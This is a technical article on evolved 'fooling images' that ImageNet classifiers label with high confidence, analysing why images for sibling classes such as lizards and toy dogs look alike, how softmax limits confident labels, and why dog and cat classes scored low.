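# Fooling images for closely related classes: why they are hard to separate, and whether one image can fool several labels

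## Evolved fooling images and the lizard and toy dog result

A fooling image is a picture that an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into named classes) labels with high confidence, although people do not recognise it as any familiar object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) introduced the term in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They generated the images with an evolutionary algorithm, and a well-known classifier labelled static as a lion and a pattern of orange on blue as a starfish, in many cases with confidence above 99%.

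One figure in the paper by Nguyen and colleagues shows that, within a single run of the search, the winning images for the labels of three kinds of lizard looked much the same. The winning images for three kinds of toy dog also resembled each other, but they didn't look like the lizard images. Within each group, a person sees nearly the same picture three times, while the classifier gives each one a different label with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues wrote only a few sentences about why images for related classes look alike and whether it makes sense to say that one image fools three labels.

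### What the classifier puts out

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. The 2012 version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of which are narrow. For example, the parent category "toy dog" includes several breeds, such as the Japanese spaniel and the Blenheim spaniel, and each breed is a separate class. Classes with the same parent are closely related classes, or siblings.

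The classifier was AlexNet, a neural network that Nguyen and colleagues took ready-trained from a software package named Caffe. Its first guess is wrong on 42.6% of test photographs, a respectable figure at the time and a poor one now. Given an image, AlexNet computes one raw score per class, 1,000 in all. These raw scores are the logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all 1,000:

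p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000))

Here z_i is the logit of class i and p_i is its probability. The classifier's confidence in a label is just this probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. They always add up to 100%, so one class can gain only what the others lose.

For the ImageNet experiments, Nguyen and colleagues fed the network ten crops of each image (the centre, the four corners and a mirrored copy of each) and averaged the ten confidences. An image that averages 99% must have scored at least 90% on every crop, so the network's confidence stays high when the image is shifted slightly or mirrored.

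### How the search breeds images

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, copies some of them with random changes, and replaces candidates with others that score higher on a fitness function. Here, an image's fitness for a class was AlexNet's confidence in that class. Nguyen and colleagues stored the images in two ways, and the storage method determines what small changes to an image are possible.

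Under the direct encoding, an image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (hue, saturation and brightness), or 196,608 for a 256 by 256 image. The list starts as random noise. Each number mutates independently, with a probability that starts at one in ten and halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like television static.

The other encoding stores an image as a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network separate from the classifier. It takes the horizontal and vertical position of each pixel and returns a colour. Each node applies a sine, a Gaussian (a bell curve), a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) or a linear function. Applying a Gaussian to the horizontal position makes the picture symmetrical from left to right, and applying a sine to the vertical position makes it repeat from top to bottom. The networks start with no hidden nodes, and evolution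 adds nodes over time, so simple regular patterns come first. Since one connection can affect every pixel, a mutation changes the whole picture at once, and a child with one slightly altered connection will often look like a variation on its parent.

CPPNs can also produce recognisable pictures. On the website PicBreeder, visitors evolve pictures by choosing which ones reproduce. They have named some after objects, and AlexNet's first label often fits the name. So the encoding did not force the fooling images to be unrecognisable, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable ones. The lizard and toy dog images use the CPPN encoding, which produced far higher confidences on ImageNet than the direct encoding did.

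The experiment uses MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps an archive of one image per class, the one with the highest confidence so far for that class. A conventional evolutionary algorithm would evolve images towards only one class or a few. At each step, MAP-Elites picks an image from the archive at random, copies it and mutates the copy. AlexNet then scores the copy on all 1,000 classes. The copy replaces the stored image for every class where it scores higher, so a single copy can replace the images for several classes.

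*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the general form of the algorithm, in which each candidate has only one place in the map. A robot design, for example, has one height and one weight, and competes only with other designs of that height and weight. An image, however, can compete in several classes at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the champion for one lizard class has a confidence of 40% and the champion for a sibling class has 25%. If a mutated copy of the first champion scores 45% for the first class and 30% for the sibling, it becomes the champion for both. The algorithm can then select the same image as a parent from either class, and the two champions diverge only as some descendants score higher for the first class and others score higher for the second.

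Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation*, used the same setup for sounds, with CPPNs, MAP-Elites and a classifier of 521 sound classes. They point out that if a candidate is stored for every class where the archive has no entry or a lower-scoring one, the first random sound fills the whole archive. When they stored each sound only under its highest-scoring class, their runs filled just 57.4% of the classes. Under the first rule, the first random image in the fooling experiment would have filled all 1,000 classes, and the later best images for each class had to descend from whatever random images came at the start.

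Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune report in *Fooling Code*, the software that goes with the paper, that one ImageNet run took about four days on 128 processor cores. The run lasted 5,000 generations and produced 1,000 finished images. They report five runs with the CPPN encoding.

### What the figure shows

The figure shows the top images for three classes under the parent "lizard" and three under "toy dog", with one row for each of two runs. Within each run, the three lizard images share one design and the three dog images share another. The second run produced different designs for the same classes.

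Nguyen and colleagues write that one "image type" receives high confidence for three types of lizards. An image type can include several images. The probabilities for a single image add up to 100%, so at most one label can receive more than 50%. If "high" means above 50%, the top-scoring images for the three lizard labels must be three different images, however alike they look.

It is harder to work out how the classifier tells these pictures apart, because Nguyen and colleagues leave out the relevant numbers. They call the scores high but don't list them for each champion in the text. They also don't report what the champion for one lizard scores on the other two, which could be a thousandth of a percent or a third of the total. They judge the images similar by eye and give no measure of distance between the images or between the CPPNs that generate them. They write that many of the images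 are related by descent, but they trace no lineage for these six classes. They don't count how many other families of classes show the pattern, so lizards and toy dogs may be typical or may be the two best examples in the archive.

### Three meanings of "hard to separate"

The claim that sibling classes are hard to separate, which the figure seems to support, can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

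It can mean that the champions look alike to people, as the figure shows. This resemblance does not limit what the network can distinguish.

It can also mean that the search has trouble finding an image that scores high on one class and low on its siblings. Nguyen and colleagues raise this possibility for the dogs and cats, which scored low as a group. They also suggest that the network may be harder to fool on these classes because it was trained on more dogs and cats, and they note that both explanations could be true. Softmax gives high confidence only when one class scores well above the rest. Because ImageNet has many dog and cat classes, evolution may rarely find an image that scores high for the Japanese spaniel without also scoring high for the Blenheim spaniel. This difficulty depends on the search as well as the classifier, so another algorithm or a longer run might find an image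 that this one missed.

The phrase can also mean that the network divides its probability among sibling classes when it classifies a given image, for example 40% for one spaniel, 35% for another and 20% for a third. You can read this split from the network's 1,000 outputs without running a search.

Each of these facts can hold without the others. Two pictures can look identical to a person while the network gives each of them 99% for a different label. A network can have low confidence on nearly every photograph of a spaniel, and a search may still find some strange pattern, far from any photograph, that it labels with high confidence. A search can also fail even though such a pattern exists. So the lizard figure is evidence that the images look alike to a person. If the scores are as high as Nguyen and colleagues indicate, the figure is also evidence against the network dividing its probability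 between similar labels, at least for these particular champions. The toy dogs are a slightly awkward case, since they too received high scores while dogs in general did not.

### Three explanations of the resemblance

One explanation is that the visible content of the picture suits all the sibling classes. An image that works for one lizard contains some colour, texture or arrangement that AlexNet has also learned to associate with other lizards, so it needs little change to work for them too. Fooling images carry traces of their target class. Once told the label, people can pick out red stitching in the baseball image and a grid of buttons in the one for a remote control. Nguyen and colleagues argue that evolution only has to produce discriminative features, which distinguish a class from the rest, and can leave out everything else about the object. Their experiment on a classifier of handwritten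 digits offers a small parallel to the lizards. Mirroring a 3 gives most of an 8, and across 50 runs the search repeatedly produced similar patterns for the two digits.

If class overlap is the right explanation, the network's next-highest outputs for a lizard champion, out of 1,000, should be for other lizards, and images for sibling classes should share features even when separate searches produce them. But overlap alone doesn't explain the high scores. Content that suited all three lizards equally would split the probability three ways, whereas each of these champions scores high on one lizard, so something must favor that class over the other two.

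A difference too small for people to notice could decide which lizard label each image gets. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that such a change can switch the label of a correctly classified photograph of a lion to "library". On this explanation, the three lizard images look the same because what people can see in them hardly affects the label. If so, someone should be able to take the champion for one lizard, alter it imperceptibly, and obtain a confident label for another lizard.

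Lions and libraries are unrelated classes, so a tiny perturbation that turns one label into the other gives no reason for the lizard images to resemble each other more than they resemble the dog images. If tiny changes could move the search from any label to any other, slight variations of one picture might have served for all 1,000 classes. Nguyen and colleagues name this as an outcome one might have expected, but they got a great variety of images. It is also doubtful that the same mechanism is at work. A lion-to-library perturbation adjusts individual pixels to exploit the network, whereas a mutation to a CPPN redraws the pattern from an altered formula, and averaging over ten crops penalises any effect that depends on exact pixel positions. Some modest difference between the lizard images must decide the label, but it may still be visible, since Nguyen and colleagues claim only that the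 images are similar.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the resemblance to common ancestry in the archive. The algorithm copies and mutates the champion for one lizard class, the mutated copy becomes the champion for another, and the two images have had little time to diverge. MAP-Elites researchers call it goal switching when the offspring of one class's champion becomes the champion of another class, and it is common. In the sound experiment, Jónsson and colleagues counted an average of 34.3 new champions per class over a run, of which 21.7, or 63.2%, came from a champion of another class. They cite a comparable figure of 17.9% from earlier work on images, where goal switching was much less frequent but not rare.

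They also traced a single lineage that leads to the champions for banjo, sitar and Carnatic music (a classical tradition of southern India). This is about the closest parallel in the sound work to a family tree for the three lizards. When they sorted the classes into musical and non-musical ones, the parents in a champion's ancestry came from its own group about seven times as often as from the other. Some of that would happen by chance, depending on how many classes are in each group.

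If shared ancestry explains why the three lizard champions look alike, a record of descent should show them branching late from a common ancestor. The resemblance should disappear if each class had its own search, with no archive to copy from. Two classes with nothing in common should also have similar champions if one champion was recently copied from the other, which class overlap does not predict.

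However, champions can be similar without being recent copies of one another. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue that the champions in a MAP-Elites archive probably lie close together in genome space because high performers have many things in common. This similarity would extend across the whole archive, so it would make ancestry harder to test for, but it wouldn't explain why the images evolved for different lizard classes resemble each other, or why those for dog classes do.

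The three explanations are compatible, and a combination seems likelier than any one of them. A mutated lizard image mostly becomes champion for classes where its features already raise the score, which tend to be other lizards, and it keeps its parent's layout. Selection within each class then favours any difference, visible or not, that raises that lizard's score above the other two. Feature overlap explains why the copy takes over another lizard class and not the teapot class, which descent alone cannot explain. But overlap doesn't explain why all three champions in a run share a design, since the second run found a different design that also worked for the same lizards. Common ancestry would account for that.

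The obvious experiment is to evolve the three lizard images in separate searches and compare them. Nguyen and colleagues mention in passing that evolving images for one class at a time did not change their results, but they show no data. They appear to mean that the search still produced fooling images, and they do not say whether the lizard images still looked alike.

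## How the softmax limits one image to one confident label

Softmax limits how many labels one image can receive with high confidence, because the 1,000 confidences for any image add up to 1. If k labels each have a confidence of at least t, their total is at least k × t, which cannot exceed 1, so k is at most 1/t. Three labels can have 33% each, and two can have 50% each. However the image was made, a single softmax can give only one label 99%, which leaves 1% for the other 999 classes to share. A model that scores each label separately does not have this limit.

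The cap still applies after averaging over the ten crops, because the confidences for each crop add up to 1 and so do their averages. But an average can hide disagreement between crops. If five crops score 100% for the agama and the other five score 100% for the whiptail (another lizard), the image averages 50% for each, although no single crop had a divided score. The 90% minimum on every crop rules this out for an image that averages 99%.

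### The lead that 99% requires

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(z_a), where z_a is the logit of class a, expresses that class's confidence through its leads over the other classes:

p_a = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−(z_a − z_j)) over all other classes j)

Softmax confidences depend only on differences between logits, so adding 10 to all 1,000 logits leaves every confidence unchanged. If the logit of class a exceeds that of each of n rivals by L, and all other classes are ignored, the confidence in class a is 1 / (1 + n × exp(−L)). This reaches 99% when L = ln(99n).

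Against one rival, the required lead is ln 99, or 4.6. The class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* has 11 lizards, from the banded gecko to the Komodo dragon, so each lizard has ten rivals and needs a lead of ln 990, or 6.9. The list also has 118 domestic dogs, from the Chihuahua to the Mexican hairless. A dog with 117 equally strong rivals needs a lead of ln 11,583, or 9.4. Eight toy breeds are listed consecutively, and a toy dog with only the other seven as rivals would need a lead of 6.5.

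The lead needed for a given confidence grows slowly with the number of rivals, but the confidence from a fixed lead falls a lot as rivals are added. A lead of 4.6 gives 99% confidence against one rival, 91% against ten and 46% against 117.

For a given lead over the runner-up, the top label's confidence is lowest when all its rivals are equally strong. If only three or four breeds come close to the Japanese spaniel and the rest trail far behind, a lead of about 6 is enough for 99% confidence. The classes left out of the calculation also matter if they come close enough. If the 989 classes that aren't lizards each trailed the top label by 10, they would together take about 4% of the probability, making 99% confidence impossible.

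On these figures, a dog class needs a logit lead at most 2.5 larger than a lizard class does. This difference may explain the trouble with dogs that Nguyen and colleagues suspected, depending on how easily the search can raise one dog's logit without raising the other dogs' logits.

### Similar classes and the last layer

The earlier layers of AlexNet turn an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. The last layer computes the logits from it. Each class has a weight vector w and a constant b, and its logit is w·h + b, where w·h means multiplying the two lists pair by pair and adding up the products. The lead of class a over class b is then

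z_a − z_b = (w_a − w_b)·h + (b_a − b_b)

A change to the image alters this lead only if it moves h along the direction w_a − w_b. If two lizard classes have similar weight vectors, most changes that raise one logit raise the other by a similar amount, so the lead hardly changes.

Suppose the two classes' weight vectors each have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.8 (the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles). Their difference then has length √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or about 0.63. If the two classes start level, a lead of 4.6 requires a shift of 4.6 / 0.63, or about 7.3, along that difference. If the vectors were at right angles, their difference would have length 1.41, and a shift of about 3.2 would be enough.

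The same geometry applies when a class has n rivals. If every pair of classes has cosine c, the shortest shift that gives one class a lead of L over each rival has length L / √((1 − c)(1 + 1/n)). The table gives this length for three cosines.

| Equally strong rivals | Lead for 99% | Shift at cosine 0 | Shift at cosine 0.25 | Shift at cosine 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
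| 10 (a lizard) | 6.9 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 14.7 |
| 117 (a dog) | 9.4 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 20.8 |

A cosine of 0.8 may well be too high for real sibling classes. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) found that 95% of the cosines between the class weight vectors of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, were below 0.1. Among the pairs they single out, alp and yurt (a round tent) have a cosine of 0.137, and eggnog and mixing bowl have 0.25. The cosines varied little across four networks, including CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet.

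The 95% figure doesn't rule out high similarity between dog classes, since pairs of dog classes make up only about 1.4% of all pairs. The plot by Mopuri and colleagues shows a block of higher values among the dog breeds, but they give no number for any pair of breeds. The exact value matters because similarity lengthens the shift by only about 15% at a cosine of 0.25 but more than doubles it at 0.8. At 0.25, the number of rivals matters far more than similarity.

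### Why photographs still flip easily

Fooling images for closely related classes are hard to separate, even though a tiny change to a photograph often turns one breed into another. The two tasks have different starting points and goals. Suppose a photograph scores 55% for one spaniel and 40% for another. The first spaniel's logit is higher by ln(55/40), or only about 0.3, and a change that reverses this small lead flips the label. The new label may have a confidence below 50%. To reach 99% against that one rival, the second spaniel's logit would have to go from 0.3 below the first's to 4.6 above it.

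Mopuri and colleagues tested DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the nearest decision boundary. On 10,000 correctly classified photographs, it nearly always just swapped the network's top two labels, and it never pushed the original label below third place.

Small leads are far from universal, however. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers against copying, describes modern networks as systematically overconfident. It reports a median top confidence above 99.999% on one benchmark of small photographs. On three benchmarks, only 13.4%, 9.4% and 2.4% of inputs had a lead below 1. Such small leads are likely to occur among photographs of similar breeds, but these figures cover all inputs together.

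The shifts in the table are also distances in feature space, so they don't measure how different two pictures look. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why with a linear model. If each of n pixel values changes by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. One crop in the fooling experiment has 227 × 227 × 3, or 154,587, values. With ε at 0.007 and an invented m of 0.01, the output rises by about 11, which is more than the lead a dog label needs over 117 rival labels.

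So even a large lead may need no visible change to the image, if someone can calculate which way to change each pixel. Evolution with CPPNs lacked this calculation and could not adjust pixels individually.

### Adding up the siblings

A network can give an image a low confidence for every lizard class and still give a probability close to 100% that it shows some lizard. Suppose that three lizard classes have a logit of 12 and the other 997 classes have a logit of 0. Each of the three gets 33.3%, and together they get 99.8%. Their probabilities can be added because softmax treats the classes as mutually exclusive. AlexNet has no output for "lizard", so the total has to be calculated from the separate classes.

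In this sense one image can fool three labels at once, though it is more accurate to say that it fools their parent category. The 33.3% on each label reflects uncertainty about which lizard it is, and only 0.2% is left for everything else. A low score for a dog breed is similarly ambiguous, because the image may not resemble a dog or may resemble many breeds equally.

Because the confidences sum to 1, a search is likely to get stuck when its image has only features that suit all the sibling classes equally. An image that suits all 1,000 classes equally gives each one 0.1%. Features that suit all 11 lizards equally can raise each of them to at most 9.1%, however strong the features are. For 118 dogs the limit is 0.85%. Beyond that limit, an image can gain confidence for its target class only through features that favour some siblings over others. General dog features therefore raise confidence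 much less than general lizard features do, which gives evolution less help early in the search.

### High confidence far from any photograph

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a network produces a large lead for a picture that resembles no photograph in its training set. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the cause is how a classifier divides the space of possible images. Training only requires boundaries that separate the photographs of one class from those of the others. The region on one side of a boundary can be much larger than the part that photographs occupy, and an image deep inside that region can get a confident label.

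Goodfellow and colleagues add that networks behave almost linearly over wide stretches of this space. A linear score keeps rising as the input moves further in a favourable direction, even beyond the training data. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network for handwritten digits and counted an error whenever any digit scored above 50%. The network made errors on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. A plain linear model with a softmax made errors on 59.8%. A radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored points, made none.

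Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned this idea into a theorem. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input unchanged. A network of ReLUs and linear layers splits the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

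If almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each logit changes at its own constant rate as α increases. The lead of the class with the highest rate over every other class grows without limit, so its confidence approaches 100%.

The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Sibling classes can meet this condition and still separate slowly. If one lizard's logit grows faster than another's by 1 for each unit of α, a logit lead of 4.6 requires an α of about 4.6, ignoring constants. If the rates differ by 0.1, it requires an α of about 46. Moving an image away from the data can therefore separate even very similar classes, but the distance needed may be large.

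The theorem guarantees high confidence for some class, but the direction of x determines which one. Reaching a chosen label is harder. In the digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, 45.3% of the false positives were 5s and none were 8s. To target a label among ten classes of small colour images, they took noise and added one step in the direction that makes the target class more likely. This worked 75.3% of the time on average, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. They expected the success rate to fall with more classes, because a step towards one class may also make another more likely. Nguyen and colleagues suspected something similar about the spaniels.

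Pixel values are also bounded, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested its effect. They multiplied random noise by α until their networks were 99.9% confident, which took a median factor between 1.5 and 28.1 depending on the dataset. Then they forced the pixels back into the valid range. At least 98.7% of the resulting images still scored above 95% confidence, though these networks had at most 100 classes. AlexNet also contains normalisation layers that fall outside the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem applies to it only by analogy.

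Later work has mostly confirmed this result and looked for remedies. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared methods on two-class problems. Every fully connected ReLU network it tested gave extreme probabilities on unfamiliar data, while nonparametric Bayesian models gave probabilities around 50%. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) restates the theorem and cautions that it is about ReLU networks.

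*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) provides more telling evidence for valid images. Its algorithm gradually changes a source image until it looks like an arbitrary other image, while the network's confidence in the original label stays high. The paper found that the high-confidence regions have a star-like shape, with long arms reaching out from the source image. It found them in convolutional networks (the family that includes AlexNet), vision transformers, and networks trained to resist small perturbations.

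Hein and colleagues proposed training a network to give all classes equal confidence on noise and on the nearby images where it is most confident. In their tests this removed most of the false confidence on noise, but scaling the input far enough still brought it back. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates the original classes far from the data, and proves that this keeps their confidence from becoming arbitrarily high. Training on stand-ins for unfamiliar images is still the more common remedy, according to *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026).

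Exaggerating the features in a lizard image multiplies one lizard's lead over another. If a photograph gives one lizard a lead of 1.5 over its only close rival, its confidence is 82%. An image that produces the same feature vector at three times the length gives it a lead of 4.5 (again leaving constants aside) and a confidence of 98.9%. Repeating a pattern across an image may have this effect. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements from their CPPN images, confidence fell in many cases, though usually only a little.

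## Scores across the thousand ImageNet classes, and the low band of dogs and cats

The encoding strongly affected the scores. Nguyen and colleagues ran each encoding five times. The median confidence across the 1,000 classes reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations with CPPNs, but only 21.59% after 20,000 generations with direct encoding. Direct encoding still produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes.

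The extra generations probably helped less than one would expect from how many there were, because the mutation rate under direct encoding keeps halving. If the halving continued to the end, mutation altered fewer than one number per copy on average from generation 15,000 onwards, so most copies in the last quarter of the run were identical to their parents.

In the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen and colleagues report AlexNet's confidence on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which the network had not trained on. The median confidence was 60.3% overall, 86.7% when the top label was correct, and 33.7% when it was wrong. A typical CPPN champion, at 88%, therefore scores about as high as a typical photograph that AlexNet classifies correctly.

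The comparison somewhat favors the fooling images, because each one is the best result of a long search for its class, while nobody picked the photographs for their scores. Nguyen and colleagues also don't break down the photographs' scores by class. AlexNet may give real photographs of a breed no more than 50%, so a fooling image that scores 50% for that breed is not necessarily weak, even compared with a starfish image at 99%.

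### Where the band lies

A median over 1,000 classes can hide a large group of low scores, since 130 classes already below the median could all drop to zero without changing it. Nguyen and colleagues found a low-scoring group of this size, classes 157 to 286, which they describe as dogs and cats. It appears as a band in their heatmap of the CPPN results, which plots each class's median confidence over five runs. A class has a low median only if it scored low in at least three runs, so one unlucky run can't have produced the band. They give no average score for these classes.

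In Hugging Face's numbering, which starts at 0, the band runs from the papillon, a toy dog breed, to the cougar. It contains 112 domestic dogs, 11 of their wild relatives (such as wolves and foxes), a hyena, five domestic cats and the cougar. But Nguyen and colleagues may have counted from 1, because the class axis of their heatmap for direct encoding starts at 1. The band would then run from the Blenheim spaniel to the Egyptian cat, which is the last domestic cat in the list.

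The Japanese spaniel, Chihuahua, Maltese, Pekinese and Shih-Tzu all come just before the band in the list, on either numbering. The Blenheim spaniel is inside the band on one numbering and outside it on the other. This is odd, because Nguyen and colleagues used the Japanese and Blenheim spaniels to illustrate why dogs score low. They may have judged the edge of the band by eye, and an error of five or six classes out of 1,000 is easy to make on a heatmap. If the edge is accurate, at least five toy breeds avoid the low scores even though they have as many sibling classes as the breeds inside the band. Neither explanation that Nguyen and colleagues offer would account for that.

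The 11 lizard classes are numbered 38 to 48, far from the low-scoring band, yet their champions look alike. The toy dog champions in the figure may come from breeds just outside the band. Even if they come from breeds inside it, a champion from one run can score high while the median over five runs is low. The low scores and the resemblance between champions are therefore separate findings, and an explanation of one may not explain the other.

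### Training data or search

The two explanations for the band predict different things about what would make a network harder to fool.

The training-data explanation is that AlexNet was trained on so many photographs of dogs and cats that it is less overfit on them. A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training photographs that don't hold for new ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network also has more units devoted to these animals. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, but it has 118 dog breeds and only 11 lizards, which adds up to about 150,000 photographs of dogs and 14,000 of lizards. If this explanation is right, larger datasets should make networks harder to fool.

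The search explanation is that evolution has difficulty raising one breed's score without also raising the scores of related breeds. It doesn't require AlexNet to have learned dogs any better than lizards. If this explanation is right, networks trained on datasets with more classes should be harder to fool, even without more photographs per class.

The domestic cats are a problem for both explanations. Nguyen and colleagues write that ImageNet has many more classes of cats than of cars, but the class list has only five domestic cats, or 13 cats including the wild ones. Four kinds of car (ambulance, beach wagon, cab and convertible) appear before the letter D in the alphabetical part of the list. The five domestic cat classes have about 6,500 training photographs in total, less than half as many as the lizards. Each of these cat classes has four domestic siblings, while each lizard class has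 ten siblings.

Based on these counts alone, domestic cats should score at least as high as lizards. They may score lower because AlexNet separates tabbies from tiger cats poorly, or because dog and wild cat classes also compete strongly with them. At least seven of the eight wild cats lie outside the band, so the low scores are harder to attribute to cats in general.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

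The easiest test uses the images already evolved. For each breed's champion, someone could add up AlexNet's confidences for all 118 dogs. Suppose the beagle champion scores 20% for beagle and 95% for dogs in total. AlexNet would then be classifying a meaningless pattern as a dog with high confidence, and only the breed would be uncertain. The search explanation predicts this result. If AlexNet is hard to fool about dogs altogether, as the training-data explanation implies, the total should be low.

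But a low total would not rule out the search explanation. General dog features alone raise each breed's confidence very little, so evolution may never have found them.

The images for this test are available through pytorch-ood, a software library for testing classifiers on unfamiliar inputs. Its *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fooling* links to an archive of ten runs with 1,000 CPPN images each.

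Another test is to evolve images for "dog" as a single target, using AlexNet's total confidence across the dog breeds as the fitness. This removes the competition between breeds without changing the network or its training data. High scores would favour the search explanation, since they would show that AlexNet is easy to fool about dogs when the breed doesn't matter.

In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune used a similar score to evolve 3D objects with CPPNs and MAP-Elites. They rendered each object from six angles and scored the renders with a version of GoogLeNet. Their preliminary experiments confirmed that specific dog breeds were hard to evolve in 3D too, so the difficulty is not confined to flat images or to AlexNet.

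To help the search, Lehman and colleagues added broader categories to the archive alongside the 1,000 classes. These came from WordNet, the database of word meanings that ImageNet's hierarchy is based on. An object's score for a broader category is the sum of its confidence scores for all the classes under it. They reasoned that an object with general dog features could later be developed into a pug or a French bulldog. Comparing the best scores for "dog" with those for single breeds would approximate the merging test.

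However, their scoring makes breeds harder to evolve than in the image experiment. They multiplied the confidences from the six renders, so an object that scores 50% for pug from every angle ends up with 1.6%. This lowers the score far more for a class that shares its probability with similar classes than for a class that has no similar ones.

A more direct test of the training-data explanation would be to retrain AlexNet on all 118 breeds with a tenth of the photographs of each, then repeat the evolution. If dogs score low because the network has learned from so many photographs of them, their scores should rise. Under the search explanation they should not rise, since every breed would still have 117 siblings, and they might even fall if the retrained network separated the breeds less well. Removing whole breeds would be less informative because it reduces both the photographs and the siblings,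 so scores should rise under either explanation.

A retraining experiment by Nguyen and colleagues bears indirectly on the question. They trained a new AlexNet with a 1,001st class of 9,000 CPPN fooling images, then evolved images to fool the new network. The median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class is a plausible alternative label for any CPPN image, much as one spaniel breed may be for an image of another, so it can lower the scores for every other class.

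But this result doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because the retrained network had also learned general features of CPPN images. It put 45 of 70 pictures from PicBreeder in the new class, although its training images included none like them.

### The searches repeated on newer networks

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 (a deeper convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer). All three classify images into the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used five random seeds for each experiment. They first kept the original budgets, which average 2,000 scored images per class for CPPNs and 8,000 for direct encoding, then ran both searches with 50,000 per class.

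They also introduced a much simpler method, SPOOF, which starts each class from its own black image. Each step sets one randomly chosen colour channel of one random pixel to a random value, and SPOOF keeps the change only if confidence in the target class rises. After 50,000 steps, it had changed between 1.25% and 3.62% of the pixels in the median image, depending on the network. SPOOF has no archive, so an image for one class never descends from another class's champion.

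The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes in percent, with the mean in brackets.

| Search | Images scored per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original budget | 2,000 | 90.81 (76.74) | 51.62 (50.44) | 79.48 (69.10) |
| CPPN, longer run | 50,000 | 99.15 (91.43) | 81.82 (72.77) | 92.41 (87.23) |
| Direct, original budget | 8,000 | 25.89 (37.83) | 28.67 (35.02) | 95.08 (93.49) |
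| Direct, longer run | 50,000 | 99.91 (93.76) | 79.51 (71.52) | 99.49 (99.13) |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85 (75.42) | 98.02 (79.53) | 99.61 (99.41) |

At the original budgets, the AlexNet medians are close to the 88.11% and 21.59% from 2014. With longer runs, however, direct encoding reaches a median of 99.91% on AlexNet. Static can therefore fool the network, and direct encoding did poorly in 2014 because that search was limited.

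A low score can reflect the search method rather than a network's resistance to fooling. On ResNet-50, neither evolutionary search gets a median score much above 80% with 50,000 images per class, but SPOOF reaches 98.02% with the same number. The network is the same, so the difference comes from the search. AlexNet's low scores for dogs could have a similar cause.

Gupta and colleagues also retrained the networks with an extra class of fooling images, but found much less protection than Nguyen and colleagues did. On AlexNet, the median CPPN score at the original budget fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%. Gupta and colleagues adjusted just the final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, which may explain much of the difference. If so, an extra class holds scores down only when the earlier layers also learn features that distinguish fooling images.

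### Whether the band persists

Gupta and colleagues plot the confidence for every class in heatmaps, but they don't discuss dogs, cats or a low band. Their mean scores limit how low the average for such a band could be. In the longer direct run on ViT-B/16, the mean was 99.13%, so the shortfalls from 100% add up to 870 percentage points across the 1,000 classes. Even if all of that came from the 130 classes in the band, those classes would average 93.3%. The same calculation for SPOOF on ViT-B/16 gives a minimum average of 95.5%.

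ViT-B/16 therefore has no deep band under these two searches, even though it has to distinguish the same 118 breeds. Having many sibling classes is not enough to keep the scores low, and neither is having a large share of dog photographs in the training data. Something about AlexNet or the CPPN search must also matter. The CPPN scores for ViT-B/16 are too low to show which, because even the longer run does not rule out a band close to zero.

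The means for AlexNet are also less informative about the dog and cat band. The band could average as little as 52% in the longer direct run and 34% in the longer CPPN run. At the original CPPN budget, or under SPOOF, the means are low enough that every class in the band could have scored zero.

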